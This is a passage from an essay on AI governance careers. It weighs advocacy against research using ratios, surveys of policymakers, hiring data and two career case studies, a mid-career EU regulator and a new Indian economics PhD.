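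|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 1 to 9 |
| 0.22 | 1.0 | 1 to 3.6 |
| 0.50 | 3.6 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 10.8 | 3 to 1 |

So the present ratio is a mistake only if α is above about 0.22, and nobody has estimated α. Green-Lowe accepts that research deserved priority ten years ago, when the field was new, so he presumably thinks the weight of advocacy has risen since.

His list of "orphaned" policies, which nobody has drafted in detail or championed, is better evidence than the ratio because it suggests there are already more ideas than anyone is using. But the comparison with builders leaves out part of the audience for research. Unlike a surveyor's plan, which serves one site, a paper on testing AI models can help a regulator in Brussels, a standards committee in Geneva and an advocate in Washington.

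Many researchers also talk to officials. Green-Lowe allows for this by supposing that they spend 10 per cent of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as full-time advocates. The ratio then falls from 3.6 to about 2.8. At that level of effectiveness, researchers would have to spend nearly half their time on advocacy for the ratio to fall to one.

When Green-Lowe began the series, his organisation had 30 days to find more money or close. It closed, so he was arguing for a kind of work that donors had just declined to fund. A former colleague later wrote that the Center had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and that offices had accepted its edits to three draft bills. The colleague admitted that nobody really knows how much difference this made, and that the Center had hired too quickly and put some people in unsuitable jobs. A researcher who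 retrained as an advocate could also end up without funding.

### Whether officials have had the conversation

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, makes a different argument for advocacy in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He thinks this is the main reason governments don't require measures that experts already recommend, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

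He also cites the nonprofit SaferAI's ratings of AI companies' risk management. The best company scored 35 per cent, and a company that adopted all its rivals' good practices would score 59. The best company could therefore gain 24 points without new research. The other 41 points would require practices that none of the companies uses, and the ratings don't show how many of those still need to be invented.

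CeSIA's head draws much of his evidence about officials from his own meetings. At least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums didn't know that serious people consider AI a big problem. Green-Lowe had similar experiences in Washington. In December 2024, staff in at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Both men have led groups that do this kind of work, and CeSIA's head tells readers to discount his claims for that reason.

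CeSIA searched the 1,534 United Nations submissions for exact words and found "takeover" in only one. A reader then used a language model to search for the idea instead, and found 108 submissions, or 7 per cent, that raised loss of control or similar concerns, including those from the African Union and South Korea's AI safety institute. CeSIA's head accepted that his search had been too narrow. With another model's help, he read 64 submissions that his tool had tagged as discussing AI that pursues its own goals, and judged that only about nine dealt with extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

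The two counts are compatible, because an organisation can worry that people will lose control of an AI system without expecting anyone to die. The higher figure matters more for policy, because a government that fears losing control of AI has reason enough to require testing and incident reports, whether or not it expects extinction.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, found something different when it surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 per cent put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI, so most seem to think the risk is already at least as high as they would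 accept. The survey closed before this year's loss-of-control incidents.

Officials who agree to answer questions about AI have probably thought about it more than their colleagues have. But many of them were already worried and policy still favoured speed, which weakens the view that awareness is the bottleneck. One respondent expected safety to remain a low priority because of domestic pressure to deregulate, which another conversation about the risk wouldn't remove.

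Conversations also change minds slowly. CeSIA's head cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. If the effects added up, it would take six conversations, or an hour, to move attitudes by about half a standard deviation. Green-Lowe estimates that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so an hour is two to three years' worth of that time. Staffers differ from voters on a doorstep, and they have surely spent more time on AI since July, but the example shows why one meeting achieves so little.

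CeSIA's head concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent sources, and he criticises funders for treating this as duplication. In one of his examples, a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded Canadian members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

A professional policy advocate who commented on the essay agreed about repetition but warned that some messages polarise their audience. He also doubted that advocates can achieve much by changing politicians' beliefs if neither donors nor voters want the policy. On this view, the shortage includes people who can measure public opinion and work out which arguments persuade whom. CeSIA's head would also like more research on this.

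He wants one advocate, or possibly three, for each researcher in American AI governance. If the total stayed at about 258 people, 73 of the roughly 200 researchers would have to become advocates to reach a ratio of one to one, and 138 would have to switch to reach three advocates per researcher.

### What research could still add

Some policies are ready to use, but others depend on tools that don't exist. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical methods available at the time. They found no way to verify whether someone was training a large model. They also found no tests for many of the risks that governments wanted developers to test for, and the tests that did exist were of uncertain value.

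Some of this is out of date, since the American executive order they examined is no longer in force and testing has improved. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute published in July, still lists system evaluations, loss-of-control risk assessment and secure testing facilities as priorities.

The head of CeSIA thinks that basic verification methods are already good enough to start with. That may be true for an agreement to exchange information about large data centres, but the claim is less convincing for a ban on large training runs, because each state would want good evidence that its rivals weren't cheating. Whistleblower protection, by contrast, needs a law and somebody to enforce it, and another technical paper would add little. The right balance between research and advocacy therefore depends on the policy.

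His argument also relies on Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much political will could reduce risk. Greenblatt first put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent in a world like today's and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. He has since raised the second figure to about 19 per cent, which cuts the estimated reduction in risk from 84 per cent to 58 per cent. In a comment on the essay, he added that the benefit depends a lot on how well governments implement the agreement. CeSIA's head replied that good implementation depends largely on political will. That is partly right, because a determined government can hire more inspectors, but they would still need a reliable way to check what a data centre is doing.

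Governance work also risks promoting the wrong rule. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration or disclosure requirements could burden researchers without making AI safer. They also point out that regulators who lack technical knowledge can misjudge risks, and give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. American aviation officials classified a piece of its flight software as low-risk, partly because their engineers didn't fully understand it. The software therefore escaped closer scrutiny and was later implicated in two fatal crashes.

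Green-Lowe is less worried about badly designed rules, since he thinks almost any AI governance policy would be a major improvement on the present. Some laws would not be, such as a weak federal statute that overrode stricter state rules. A commenter on the CeSIA essay warned that systems that keep learning after release might make today's tests obsolete. If advocates got those tests written into law, developers could comply while nobody checked for the new danger. CeSIA's head replied that governments will learn whether current measures work only by using them. This is a good reason for statutes to require testing without specifying the tests.

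The two camps disagree less than the essay's title suggests. CeSIA's head says his argument is not a reason to stop research, and he asks for more work on what regulators should demand of companies and more experiments that show how AI misbehaves.

The shortage may also have shifted to a different kind of work since the break-in at Hugging Face. CeSIA's head wrote his essay just before the break-in, when the obvious problem was getting politicians interested. By autumn, members of Congress had several competing proposals and couldn't agree on one text. More people warning them about AI wouldn't resolve that disagreement. They could use people who know how to draft a bill, count votes and persuade rival sponsors to merge their proposals, and far fewer people can do that than can write a briefing paper.

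### Where employers report shortages

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to choose, from 14 areas of work, up to three that should get significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between the United States and China ranked near the top. Technical safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15 per cent. Attendees who wrote papers for the event broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent rather than money.

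This result only moderately supports advocacy. "Policy and governance" was a separate option and includes research, so the result doesn't show that these leaders wanted fewer governance researchers. The published results cover only 59 people at an event for those already worried about existential risk. One reader objected that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views and had given them papers by prominent members of the same circle. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably formed their opinions long before the event.

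A review of published hiring information from spring 2026 projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in AI safety during the year, many of them in technical work. It found only 15 to 20 fellowships in governance and policy, and its guess for their combined graduates is in the mid-hundreds each year.

That is still a lot of people for a field of about 500. If the field grows by 30 per cent a year, it needs around 150 newcomers, so 450 graduates would mean three for each new place, not counting applicants from elsewhere. Some graduates will join larger think tanks or civil services that the count of 500 leaves out. Even so, the field doesn't seem to be short of beginners who have done a fellowship.

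The review suggests that the field is short of experienced political operators and people who understand both the technology and policymaking. Across AI safety, employers also struggle to find senior staff who can supervise beginners or run an organisation. One such person may be worth more than several junior researchers, because junior researchers may not find jobs without someone to supervise them.

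The evidence on governance hiring is limited. The most thorough public account found for this report dates from 2023, and its writer was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. She had worked in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot. Her figures for fellowships came from her own unpublished research.

Some useful governance work also goes undone because nobody funds it, not because employers can't fill the jobs. The Center for AI Policy, for example, lost its staff because it ran out of money. Other advocates have been better funded. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* quotes an assessment that Americans for Responsible Innovation had received large grants and was less short of funds, and that the Future of Life Institute had received a very large grant.

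Some groups struggle partly because of tax law. Americans can't deduct donations to organisations whose main work is lobbying, and many foundations and employers' donation schemes can't give to them at all. Someone who raises enough money for two salaries may help such a group more than someone who applies to work there.

Public bodies also struggle to match private salaries. Reuel and colleagues cite a 2017 source, now dated, showing that less than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65 per cent went to companies.

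### Five destinations compared

The table compares five places where a newcomer could work. Nobody has good data on how long it takes to enter each, so the times are rough guesses for someone who already has relevant experience.

| Destination | What is scarce | Time to enter | Location and citizenship | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance research | Senior supervisors; people with technical and policy skills | Three months to a year | Few limits | Reliance on a few donors; rewards for novelty over usefulness |
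| Advocacy | Political experience; trusted contacts; money for salaries | Months with contacts, years without | Usually a capital city | Donors want visible wins |
| Government service | Technical staff; experienced investigators | Several months to over a year | Often citizenship, sometimes security clearance | Possible later jobs at the companies officials oversee |
| Company policy teams | Unclear, as there is little public evidence | Months | Company offices or a capital city | The employer pays for, and may profit from, the advice |
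| Economics of diffusion | Work on transformative AI, poorer countries and public administration | Usually a PhD first | Few limits, except in government posts | Companies control much of the data |

Research and advocacy groups rely heavily on donors. One funder, Coefficient Giving, probably provides more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so a group that disagrees with it about strategy may have few other places to apply.

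Officials have the most direct influence on rules but usually can't campaign for them. Someone who joins a regulator to push for a pause in AI development will probably be frustrated, and could damage the regulator's reputation for fairness. Someone who wants to find out whether companies keep their promises would be much happier there.

Company policy staff may learn about new models months before the public does. CeSIA's head thinks AI companies' employees have unusual leverage because heads of state readily meet the companies' chief executives. Staff can sign public statements, resign in protest, or press those executives to speak more frankly about risk. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic apparently prompted senators to negotiate a safety bill, though he was a researcher and most resignations get far less attention. Staff who own shares in their company lose money if they help pass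 a rule that hurts it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether this has affected their advice.

### A mid-career civil servant

Someone who has spent fifteen years at a product-safety regulator in an EU country would know how to open an investigation, how companies delay one, and who has to approve a new rule, but might never have tested an AI model.

If she moved into research, she would compete with hundreds of fellowship graduates and use little of what she knows. Advocacy would suit her better, because employers say they lack people with political experience. But she would have to leave a secure job for one that depends on donors, and her contacts are mostly in her country's civil service rather than in parliament.

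The European AI Office looks like the best match for her. Its unit for the most capable models is reportedly short of about 110 people, and she already has the right citizenship. She would probably fill a gap rather than displace someone equally good.

Recruitment could be slow, so she should ask for AI cases at her own regulator while she waits. She could then do something useful immediately and find out whether she likes the work. She would need to learn how developers train and test models, but she doesn't have to become an engineer. The Boeing case suggests she needs to know enough to notice when a company's description of a risk doesn't make sense and to call in a specialist.

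An American in the same position has a harder choice, because the federal testing centre is small and has been losing staff. They might achieve more in the Commerce Department's export-control office, which acted within weeks of the Megaspeed revelations, or on the staff of a congressional committee. The new Congress will need people who know how to demand documents and use them in a useful investigation.

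### A new economics PhD

Suppose a 29-year-old Indian citizen has just finished a doctorate in public finance at an American university and has no political experience. Jobs in the US government may be closed to her, and full-time advocacy would probably waste her training unless she finds that she enjoys persuading people.

Far fewer people in this field have a doctorate like hers than have held a governance fellowship, and fewer still of those with the doctorate work on poorer countries. She could study how India should tax foreign AI suppliers if its call centres and software firms lose business to them. Few people have both the technical skill to answer that and the contacts to interest an Indian ministry.

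A university post would give her independence, but journals may not want a paper about an economy that doesn't exist yet. She could reduce the risk by writing one paper on how Indian firms use AI now and another on what happens if AI can do most of their work. The data from the first would also make the second more credible.

An AI company could offer a researcher a higher salary and better data. Before accepting, she should find out whether she could publish results the company disliked, and get the answer in writing. Even then, a finance ministry might trust her advice less if she worked for the company.

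If India's finance ministry offered her a post on this subject, she should probably take it over a university job. She would write less research, but the ministry would gain someone who could read other people's research and turn it into a draft tax law. If the ministry offered only an occasional advisory role, she could combine it with the university job and learn which questions officials need answered.
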